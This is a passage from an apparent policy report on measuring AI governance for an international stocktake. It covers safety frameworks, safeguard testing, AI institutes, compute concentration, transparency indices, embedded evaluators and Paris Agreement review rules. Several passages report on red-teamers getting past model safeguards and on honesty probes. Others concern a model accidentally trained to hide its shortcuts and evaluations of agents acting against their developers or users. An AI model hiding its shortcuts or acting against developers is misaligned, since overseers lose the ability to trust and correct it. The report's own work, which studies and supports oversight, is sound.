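The 12 frameworks also differ considerably in content. In December 2025, METR found that all of them described protections for released models, but only nine defined the capabilities that would call for stronger protections, and eight stated conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was around 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice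 from every framework would reach 54%.

The conditions for stopping have since become weaker. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to their limits. All four still have a framework, so the number of companies with one didn't change.

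The experts' grades for frameworks are another reason to distrust the count. xAI has published a framework and got a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies without one, got a D-, only a third of a grade lower, largely thanks to the rules China imposes on them.

### What happens when a company updates its plan

An update can weaken a company's commitments. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment, and found roughly 300 substantive changes to existing commitments. In three quarters of them, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so these three kinds of change made up just under half of all changes.

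One of the weakened commitments concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020–2024. When it announced the revision, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new version refers only to "historical rates", without a specific period that outsiders could use to calculate the acceleration.

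Readers who rely on such announcements will miss many changes. Zhu's strict test counted a change as announced only if the company's own account identified both the change and its direction. By that test, companies left 64% of changes unannounced, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. A looser test, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment, put the overall figure at 30%. These results call for some caution because Zhu was the only human coder and used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and the checks. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change, but much less about whether the change was a weakening.

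A stocktake could report how many commitments companies have strengthened, weakened and added since the last review. That would take more work than counting frameworks, but a rise in weakened commitments would be easier to interpret than a rise from 12 frameworks to 13.

New laws are also changing what the count measures, because once a government requires a framework, the number of companies that have one mostly reflects how many the law covers. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The think tank Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. If other countries copied California, the count might rise sharply, and a reader could mistake new legal duties for new concern about safety.

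### Testing the protections themselves

A framework describes how a company intends to protect a model. Testers can check the protections by trying to get past them and recording how long it takes. Skilled testers have generally succeeded eventually, but the best-protected models now take longer to get past than they used to. Hours of expert effort would therefore be a useful measure for a review, because the number falls when a protection gets worse.

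In an invented example, testers spend up to 40 hours on each of four models. In 2028 they get past the models' protections after 1, 3, 5 and 8 hours, so the median is 4 hours. In 2030 they need 20 hours for one model and 30 for another, give up on a third after 40, and get past the fourth model's protections in an hour. The median is now 25 hours, about six times as long. But someone who wants to misuse AI will pick the fourth model, which is as easy to misuse as the weakest one was in 2028. A review should publish the weakest result beside the median, along with how capable that model is.

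The fourth model could well be one that anyone can download. The United Nations panel judges that developers have almost no ability to prevent the misuse of such models, because other people can retrain them for malicious purposes. For models that stay on the company's own computers, the panel rates this ability as the highest available but still insufficient. An average over both kinds would depend mainly on how many of each the testers picked.

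The result also depends on the testers' skill. If the testers improve between two reviews, safeguards will seem to have improved less than they have. They could correct for this by attacking one of the 2028 models again in 2030. If they get past its safeguards in half the time, the other 2030 results are probably too low by a similar factor.

The UN panel's tally of more than 40 types of governance instrument has the same weakness as a count of frameworks, because few of the instruments come with a way to measure their effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others have tools that measure only inputs. The panel warns that governance may become symbolic. A rise to 50 types next year could mean that governments had closed some gaps, or that they had added instruments nobody evaluates. The panel has suggested a separate brief on how to evaluate these instruments, which would be more useful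 to a stocktake than a new total.

### Institutes under new names

In November 2023, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes within the same week. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, which the OECD (2026) says reflects a broader mandate covering both safety and security. In June 2025, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The blog hey.paris argues that the American government dropped the word "safety" because it implied constraints on industry, and that CAISI now mainly helps AI systems reach the market faster. That may be too harsh, since CAISI still does technical work such as developing standards for AI agents, but its priorities have clearly shifted.

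The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name, changing from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. hey.paris lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and, "nominally", the United States. China isn't a member, although Beijing has an institute for AI safety and governance. A secretariat that counted bodies with "safety" in their name would have recorded a sharp drop in 2025, even though much of the testing continued. It would also have missed the EU, which gave this work to an AI Office.

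The table compares the British, American and EU bodies. The British staff figure and the description of the EU's powers come from the personal site veda.ng, the British budget figure from hey.paris, and the number of systems tested from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*.

| Body | Resources | Power over developers | Work on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £100 million | Tests models by agreement with companies | Has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems |
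| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with companies | Has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models jointly with the UK |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Inspections and fines, since 2 August 2026 | Receives companies' safety frameworks and serious incident reports |

Australia has committed A$29.9 million to its own institute. Before comparing that with the UK's £100 million, a reviewer would need to know how many years each sum covers and whether it pays for computing power as well as salaries. The UK's count of 30 systems the institute has tested is cumulative, so it can only rise. The number of frontier models the institute tested in a year, alongside the number released, would be more informative.

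More institutes don't necessarily mean more testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rated 24 countries on 22 aspects of their readiness to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had dedicated regulators. Only seven had fairly stable arrangements for providing the money and capacity to carry out policy, and only five for limiting how companies deploy risky systems. Governments seem to find it easier to set up a body than to equip it. The situation worldwide is probably worse, because 13 of the 24 are high-income countries and only three are in the two lowest income groups.

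A stocktake could use the network's work on testing. The network's members tested AI agents together in July 2025, and in February 2026 it published points of agreement on how to run automated tests. If two institutes run the same test in the same way, a review can check one result against the other. But only seven of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for sharing information on risks across borders and holding joint exercises, though 14 took part in international bodies of some kind.

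### Why access may matter more than headcount

A hundred testers who can use only the public version of a model will learn roughly what a hundred skilled customers could. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 40% of attempts, and its safeguards block 95% of the attempts that would have worked. Testers using the public version will succeed 2% of the time. If they try 50 times, there is a 36% chance that they will never succeed, and they may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Testers using a version without safeguards need only ten attempts to cut that chance to 0.6%. They would need about 250 attempts with the public version. Missing the ability matters because someone may later find a way round the safeguards or steal the model.

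Extra staff do not help with questions that require access only the developer can give. Researchers can train a program on the calculations inside a model to estimate whether the model is being honest, but the UN panel says outsiders can do this with closed models only if the company gives them deeper access. Outsiders also need information about the training to find out whether a developer has accidentally trained a model to hide its shortcuts, as Google did. Some developers have begun to give this kind of access to private evaluators who work inside the company, but a count of public institutes would leave those evaluators out.

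Legal powers can matter more than either staff or access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The model returned in July. CAISI is part of the department, but nobody could have predicted the order from CAISI's staff or budget. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has had its powers in writing for only four months and has yet to show how it will use them.

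Headcount matters once an institute has access to models, because a small team can examine only a few of them properly. For each institute, a review could therefore report the share of the year's frontier models that it examined before release, split by whether it had access to the public version, a version without safeguards, or the model's inner workings. A rise in the last two would mean that governments rely less on companies' own claims about their models.

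### Where the 75% comes from

The UN panel reports that 75% of computing power is in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else, which looks like a ready-made indicator. The panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, built their dataset from company announcements, existing lists and web searches.

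The data include AI supercomputers on a single campus that, when they first went into operation, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The country shares are for March 2025, and the panel published them 16 months later, in July 2026. The performance of the leading system had been doubling every nine months. If that continued, the largest machine in July 2026 was more than three times as powerful as any in the data.

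Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They believe the split between countries is broadly representative, but even a modest error could noticeably change a country's share. If the dataset covers 15% of capacity and China has a quarter of the rest, China's true share is about 24%, not the 15% it has in the dataset.

The shares also show only where the machines are. Many can be used through cloud services, so a company in Brazil can train a model in Virginia. Epoch AI has published newer data on who owns AI chips and who uses them, but its ownership data doesn't cover where the chips are.

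| Question | Most recent figure | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the machines? | United States 75%, China 15%, others 10% | March 2025 | Covers 10–20% of world capacity |
| Who owns the chips? | Five American companies own 71% | End of 2025 | Leaves out chips smuggled into China |
| Who uses them? | Separate estimates for five leading developers | September 2026 | Leaves out everyone else |

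The ownership estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* start from chip makers' sales, so they cover far more of the world's capacity than a search for known clusters can. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had a combined share of 63% at the start of 2024. But a chip's owner often isn't its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, mostly from these five companies, so an ownership table would make two of the world's leading AI developers look insignificant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of use, which are meant to fill that gap.

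### What a concentration index leaves out

Economists often combine a set of shares into one index by squaring each share and adding the results. For the UN panel's figures, the two large shares give 0.75² + 0.15² = 0.585. The remaining 10% adds at most 0.01, even if one country has all of it, so the index is about 0.59. It would be 1 if one country had all the computing power. The index is also the probability that two units of computing power, picked at random, are in the same country.

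The index would be the same if China had 75% and the United States 15%, although few governments would regard the two situations as equivalent. Squaring also gives small shares very little weight. If every other country lost its computing power, leaving the United States with 70% and China with 30%, the index would fall slightly, to 0.58. A review would then report that computing power had become a little less concentrated, even though some 190 countries had lost all of theirs that year.

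The result also depends on whether computing power is grouped by company, country or sector. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's holding at about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. If the other four companies divide the remaining 46 points equally and everyone else owns very little each, the index by company is about 0.12. That suggests healthy competition between companies, but all five are American, so the index by owners' country would be much higher. In Pilz and colleagues' data, which group computing power by sector, companies' share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. A government may therefore have no right to use a large machine on its own territory.

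An index built from shares also leaves out total computing power. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) A country with 1% of that total has 150,000 H100 equivalents, three quarters as many as the largest AI supercomputer had in March 2025. It could probably train a very capable model, even though its share is too small to affect the index.

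A rise in the index would have both advantages and risks. If most of the machines are in one or two countries, a treaty on AI development needs fewer signatories to be effective. But the UN panel warns that concentration could undermine democratic accountability, and that a country could coerce others by withdrawing access to its computing power. A government's view of a rise would depend on whether it hosts the machines.

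A review could look at chip production for an early sign of where the shares are heading. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's share therefore depends heavily on what it can buy abroad, and a change in American export rules could affect it more than anything the Chinese government does.

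### Which countries could report what

Any government could report whether it has a public body that tests AI models and, if so, its staff numbers, cost and legal powers. Even a report that no such body exists would be informative. Governments could also report the large AI data centres on their territory, since these need land and a lot of electricity.

Few governments could report anything about companies' frameworks. Nine of the 12 companies with one are American or belong to an American company, and the other three are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Nearly every other country would report zero only because it has no frontier developer, so the form should allow "not applicable". Only governments with skilled testers and access to the models could provide test results on safeguards. Figures on chip ownership would have to come mainly from American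 and Chinese companies, or from a tracker such as Epoch AI.

Even simple questions would be new work for many foreign ministries. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A government without a strategy could still fill in a one-page form about its institute, but it would leave most of a form covering safeguards, institutes and computing power blank.

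## Where the data would come from

Governments can report their greenhouse gas emissions because they already hold most of the facts. An energy ministry knows roughly how much coal the country's power stations burn, since it licenses, taxes or owns them, and it multiplies that amount by a standard factor. If the stations burn 10 million tonnes and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country reports 24 million tonnes. The IPCC publishes the method, every government fills in the same tables, and foreign experts review the resulting inventory. Parties to the Paris Agreement file an inventory at least every two years, though the least developed countries and small island states may choose when to report.

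Outsiders can check much of an inventory against trade records, and can sometimes obtain one that a government hasn't filed. After the United States missed its filing deadline in April 2025, the Environmental Defense Fund, a nonprofit, got the finished inventory through the Freedom of Information Act and published it.

A few companies hold most of the data an AI stocktake would need. They know how much computing power they used to train a model, how often its safeguards failed in testing and how many people use it. Few ministries collect these numbers, and most governments have no frontier developer on their territory to ask.

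### Where the headline figures begin

The summary of the United Nations panel's July 2026 report contains three figures that others are likely to repeat, none of which originated with a government.

| Figure | Who worked it out | Raw material |
|---|---|---|
| The US has 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers | Pilz and colleagues, some of them at Epoch AI | Company announcements, existing lists and web searches |
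| Certain software tasks that AI can do double in length every four to seven months | "One study", in the panel's words; the range matches METR's work | METR's own tasks, run on models that companies mostly gave it access to |
| Over a billion people use conversational AI every week | Companies, or analysts working from surveys and web traffic | Above all, companies' counts of their own users |

Agreement between reports often isn't confirmation, because the reports may share a source. The October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report gives a length for the software tasks AI systems can complete that fits METR's measurements, and the 2026 edition's count of 12 companies with safety frameworks equals METR's count. A mistake at METR could therefore appear in several international reports and look like a consensus.

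### What companies choose to publish

A company that releases a new model usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests that staff ran on it and the safeguards around it. These cards tell outsiders a great deal, but each company picks its own tests and can drop one from the next card, so a reviewer can't count on finding the same measurement across companies or from one card to the next.

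Researchers at Stanford University use company documents to score developers on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives one point for each of 100 indicators a developer satisfies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each.

The fall in the average score probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If eight returning companies averaged 50 and five newcomers averaged 24, the average for all 13 would be 40, even though the returning companies had lost only eight points. A stocktake that used the index would also need a figure that tracks the same companies on the same questions from one edition to the next.

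Some points also depend on fine judgements. The scorers gave OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data (Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*) and Anthropic 1 (Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*). Both companies mentioned public web pages, third parties and users. Anthropic also described paid contractors, data it generated itself and how its web crawler behaves. Its answer was more detailed, but neither answer would let an outsider check what went into the model.

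Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025, companies all answer the same questions about how they manage risk. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, but no Chinese developer took part. Participation is voluntary, and companies write their own answers, mostly in prose. A reviewer could count the participants or read their answers, but would struggle to identify a trend.

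### What the law adds

The EU and California both oblige developers to disclose more, though much of it goes only to officials.

| Law | Anyone can read | Only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model; a list of the models that pose "systemic risk" | Technical documentation, including computing power and test results, on request; serious incident reports |
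| California's SB 53 | The company's safety framework; a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally; incident reports |

The EU's AI Office can obtain several of the numbers a stocktake would need, but its staff must keep them confidential. The AI Act does let the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed agreements to protect it, which could be a starting point for wider sharing.

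In California, companies may leave trade secrets and information that would endanger security out of their public documents. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An international review could easily copy that rule, and readers who know that a number exists could at least ask for it.

### The trackers

When companies publish nothing, independent trackers such as Epoch AI can estimate the computing power used in a training run from the hardware. For example, a 90-day run on 20,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second, takes about 5.4 × 10^25 operations if the chips average 35% of that maximum and 7.8 × 10^25 if they average 50%. Outsiders rarely know that percentage, and for many recent models they don't know the number of chips or days either.

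Epoch AI gets much of its money from philanthropy, chiefly Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has also worked for the companies it tracks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics test that both international reports use to show progress, and has access to most of its questions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, weeks after it released the test. The scores may still be sound, but OpenAI is one of the companies with most to gain from them.

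METR refuses payment from AI companies but relies on them for access to models. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided this access and let it use the models for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and companies took part in 12. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so a government that wants a second opinion on METR's findings may end up consulting an organization METR has worked with.

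Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, is the best known of the three. Its sponsors have included Google and OpenAI. It mostly compiles other people's data. Its figures on notable models come largely from Epoch AI and its incident totals from the AI Incident Database, so a review that also cited those two sources would count the same data twice.

The differences would matter if one of these organisations closed. If the AI Index closed, governments would lose little original measurement. Epoch AI's published data would survive, since anyone may reuse them, but they would soon be out of date. Losing METR would do the most damage to trend data, because most of its tasks are private and a successor without them could not continue the time-horizon series.

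Organisations that depend on donations could plausibly close. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still seeking funds and estimated that it needed about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026. Governments that planned to rely on METR could ask it to deposit sealed copies of its tasks, timings and code with a public institute.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic brought outside evaluators onto its premises and OpenAI agreed to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't make public, and these would be among the most useful data for a stocktake.

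OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

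The terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI differ in ways that affect what the public will learn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) covers METR's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers its own.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
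| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company can remove | Anything in set categories, such as customer data or model architecture; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
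| What evaluators may disclose regardless | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions limit their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Neither company can suppress a conclusion just because it is unwelcome. But Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

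Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits may leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models would act against users.

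METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an insider can add and how much the public still can't see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of this estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On that index, Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while the figure for all developers together is 1.4.

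The team could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, the company stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and treated a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. A stocktake that recorded "less than 2" would have been accurate but would have missed the most important point, that the estimate was close to 2 and might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

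Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and published a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because they could speed up other developers. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

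### Seven pages in Washington

Governments also withhold information about AI. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which had led to the release of the American emissions inventory a year earlier. It also asked who the framework's "trusted partners" were and what legal authority the government was relying on.

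On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records on the AI testing framework, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). Officials withheld the seven-page framework itself under exemptions for classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. They had reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

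The law did force the government to list each record it withheld, with a description and its reasons, much as METR listed the evidence it couldn't discuss. So outsiders know that the framework exists, along with its length and date, but not which models it covers or who tests them. If the stocktake entry for the United States, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, read "tests frontier models before release", nobody outside the process could tell what that meant.

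### Three ways to get the numbers

Governments could require developers to report the same figures to an international secretariat. Nuclear safeguards work in roughly this way, with states declaring their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations and keep the details confidential. Mandatory reports would give a stocktake complete data using the same definitions, which no other source can offer.

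Companies would object, as Anthropic did when it refused the British committee, that a leak could hand years of work to their competitors. Security services would add that foreign spies would want a file on which models are best at breaking into networks, and that an international secretariat would employ people from rival countries. METR has acknowledged that disclosure duties might also discourage developers from looking for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Reporting how hard each company searched would reduce the incentive not to look, but not remove it.

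A trusted intermediary could also collect the data in confidence and publish only combined results. METR tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and METR wrote one overall assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

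Companies can object that a combined figure reveals too much when there are so few developers. Suppose a published total shows that four companies use 100 units of computing power on research. The one that uses 40 knows that its rivals use 60. If a second has announced 35, the first knows that the other two use 25 between them, and once either of those publishes its own figure, the first can work out all four. Removing company names doesn't prevent this. California will face the same difficulty from 2027, when officials start publishing an anonymised yearly summary of incident reports from perhaps five to eight companies.

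The intermediary could instead publish broader statements, such as that two of the four developers have passed a certain threshold. Governments would get less precise information but would still learn which way the indicator is moving.

Security services worry that the intermediary would hold several companies' secrets in one place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models, known only to the researchers who work on them. Such rules make theft harder, but they also mean fewer colleagues can spot an error.

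Governments could also buy independent measurements. Testers can download open models without a company's permission and pay for access to most others. Even at twice METR's $5 million for a line of work, the bill would be tiny compared with the cost of one large data centre. If several governments shared the cost, a tracker would be harder to shut down and harder for any one of them to pressure.

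Companies can fairly object that outsiders may test a model badly. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has noted that a weaker model with better surrounding software can beat a stronger one, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Security services may prefer that nobody publishes which model is best at designing a cyberattack. As one remedy, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their private tests to third parties, which would keep the questions secret and publish the scores. The proposal follows the example of Euro NCAP, which has rated the crash safety of new cars since 1997. Manufacturers join it voluntarily because a good rating helps them.

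Purchased measurements would cover capability trends and, through trackers like Epoch AI, much of the data on computing power. They would reveal little about unreleased models or how developers use AI in their own research. To measure those, governments will need evaluators inside the companies, and someone has to pay the evaluators and guarantee their access. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could do this. Governments would be wise to write their own version, since regulators rarely let banks draft the terms of examiners' access.

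## Findings about the world, or about each country and company

A secretariat that collects data on AI safeguards, testing and computing power has to decide whether to name the countries and companies the data describe. The Paris stocktake doesn't name countries, because its outputs must have "no individual Party focus". That rule came out of a long dispute over who may judge whose promises. A review of AI would probably start a similar dispute, but so few countries and companies are at the frontier that leaving out their names would hide very little.

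### Why the Paris rules protect individual countries

In December 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, governments met in Lima to settle how they would prepare their first pledges. According to the Third World Network (TWN), an advocacy group that follows the talks from a developing-country viewpoint, developed countries wanted a review in June 2015 of whether the pledges would together keep warming below 2 °C. IEMA's *Negotiators disagree over scrutiny of climate pledges* reports that some governments wanted to go further and let the UN challenge any country whose pledge was inadequate.

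The opposition came mainly from the like-minded developing countries, a negotiating group that includes China, India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia (the Wuppertal Institute's *Lima Climate Report* describes its positions). China and India argued that judging whether a pledge was adequate would violate national sovereignty. They also considered developing countries' pledges voluntary and therefore not open to review, according to NewsClick's *Lima climate summit*. The group would not accept a review of pledges without a review of the money available to help poorer countries, the researcher Harro van Asselt said in an interview with the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI). Its members feared that outsiders would grade them on emissions without grading the countries that had caused most of the warming on finance.

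The only part kept was a report by the UN climate secretariat, which would add up the pledges a month before the Paris conference. No government had to respond to it. NewsClick points out that this also let the United States avoid scrutiny. Van Asselt doubted that a formal review would have changed the American or Chinese pledge, but thought it would have helped other countries understand the assumptions behind those pledges.

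Developed countries also wanted to avoid some comparisons. When governments wrote the rules for the Paris Agreement's stocktake in Katowice in 2018, developing countries wanted it to use indicators of fairness, such as each country's historical responsibility for warming. According to Raman's *The key decisions on the Paris Agreement implementation rules*, the United States and its allies in the Umbrella Group, a bloc of developed countries outside the EU, strongly opposed this. The final text includes a promise to consider equity throughout the stocktake but none of these indicators. Its list of information sources covers fairness only as countries describe it in their own pledges. A rule against naming individual countries suited both sides, because each had resisted the measure on which it would look worst.

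The Paris Agreement provides for scrutiny of individual countries in articles other than the one on the stocktake. Under Article 13, experts review each country's reports on its emissions and on progress towards its pledge, though they may not judge whether the pledge is adequate. Article 15 sets up a compliance committee. In *The global stocktake*, a legal commentary, Peeters (2021) notes that pointing out one country's shortcomings is very sensitive. She also discusses the lawyer Alexander Zahar's argument that nobody can assess fairness without looking at individual countries. In his reading, the rules let delegates discuss individual countries at length during a stocktake, as long as the formal outputs don't discuss them.

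The like-minded group has continued to defend the rule and quoted it in its submission before the 2023 conference in Dubai (LMDC, 2023). In June 2025 the dispute moved on to how often even collective findings may be published. Developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted yearly reports assessing collective progress. According to TWN, India, China, the Arab Group and others replied that these would be miniature stocktakes every year, when the treaty provides for one every five years. The draft decision that followed, UNFCCC's *Matters related to the global stocktake* (2025), promised a "facilitative and non-prescriptive" dialogue. Governments that propose yearly AI indicators are likely to meet the same objection.

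### What collective findings gain and lose

The rule's main benefit is that it encourages countries to take part. China and India are among the largest emitters, and a stocktake without them would have been of little use. Collective findings also make it easier for governments to be candid. In Dubai, they could admit that they were "not yet collectively on track" without any delegation having to defend its own record. A government also has less reason to manipulate its figures when they are combined into a world total.

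A simple ranking would also be unfair, because it would ignore differences between countries. Nepal made most of its emissions cuts conditional on foreign support, and New Zealand did not. A table that listed both by percentage would mostly reflect how rich they are.

The drawback of a collective finding is that nobody is held responsible for a failure. Suppose ten countries each promise to cut their emissions by 10 tonnes, and the total falls by 90 tonnes instead of 100. Every country may have fallen one tonne short, in which case all of them need slightly better policies, or nine may have kept their promises while one did nothing. A finding of "90% delivered" fits both cases, and the country that did nothing can sign it without embarrassment. If one of the others had cut an extra 10 tonnes, the finding would be that the world had met its target.

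### Outsiders supply the names

The advocacy group EcoEquity complained in its *"Equity Working Group" submission to the Global Stocktake* (2022) that governments could not agree on even a "vague and toothless" assessment of individual pledges. Activists and research organisations therefore took on the assessment themselves.

UNEP's Emissions Gap Report covers the global gap and also compares each G20 member's expected emissions with its target. G20 members produce about three quarters of the world's emissions. Although UNEP is a UN body, the Paris rule doesn't apply to the report because governments do not negotiate its text.

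The Climate Action Tracker rates about 40 countries on a five-step scale from "1.5 °C Paris Agreement compatible" to "critically insufficient". It compares each country's target, and separately its current policies, with two benchmarks. One is the emissions the country would have if the world made its cuts wherever they are cheapest. The other is the country's fair share of the effort, which the Tracker estimates by combining published studies that use different ideas of fairness, such as historical responsibility or ability to pay. It also rates the climate finance that rich countries provide.

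The two benchmarks can differ widely. In an invented example, a rich country emits 100 tonnes. It would emit 50 on the cheapest global path, but its fair share is only 10. A target of 50 would meet the first benchmark and miss the second by 40 tonnes, which the country could make up by paying for cuts abroad. A poor country's fair share may be higher than its emissions on the cheapest path, and the difference is the amount of its cuts that others should pay for.

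The Tracker had to settle the question of fairness that governments left open in Katowice. It can do so because its ratings don't need governments' approval. Anyone rating countries' AI policies would lack both benchmarks, since no model calculates how much AI safety each country should provide.

### Governments that do name each other

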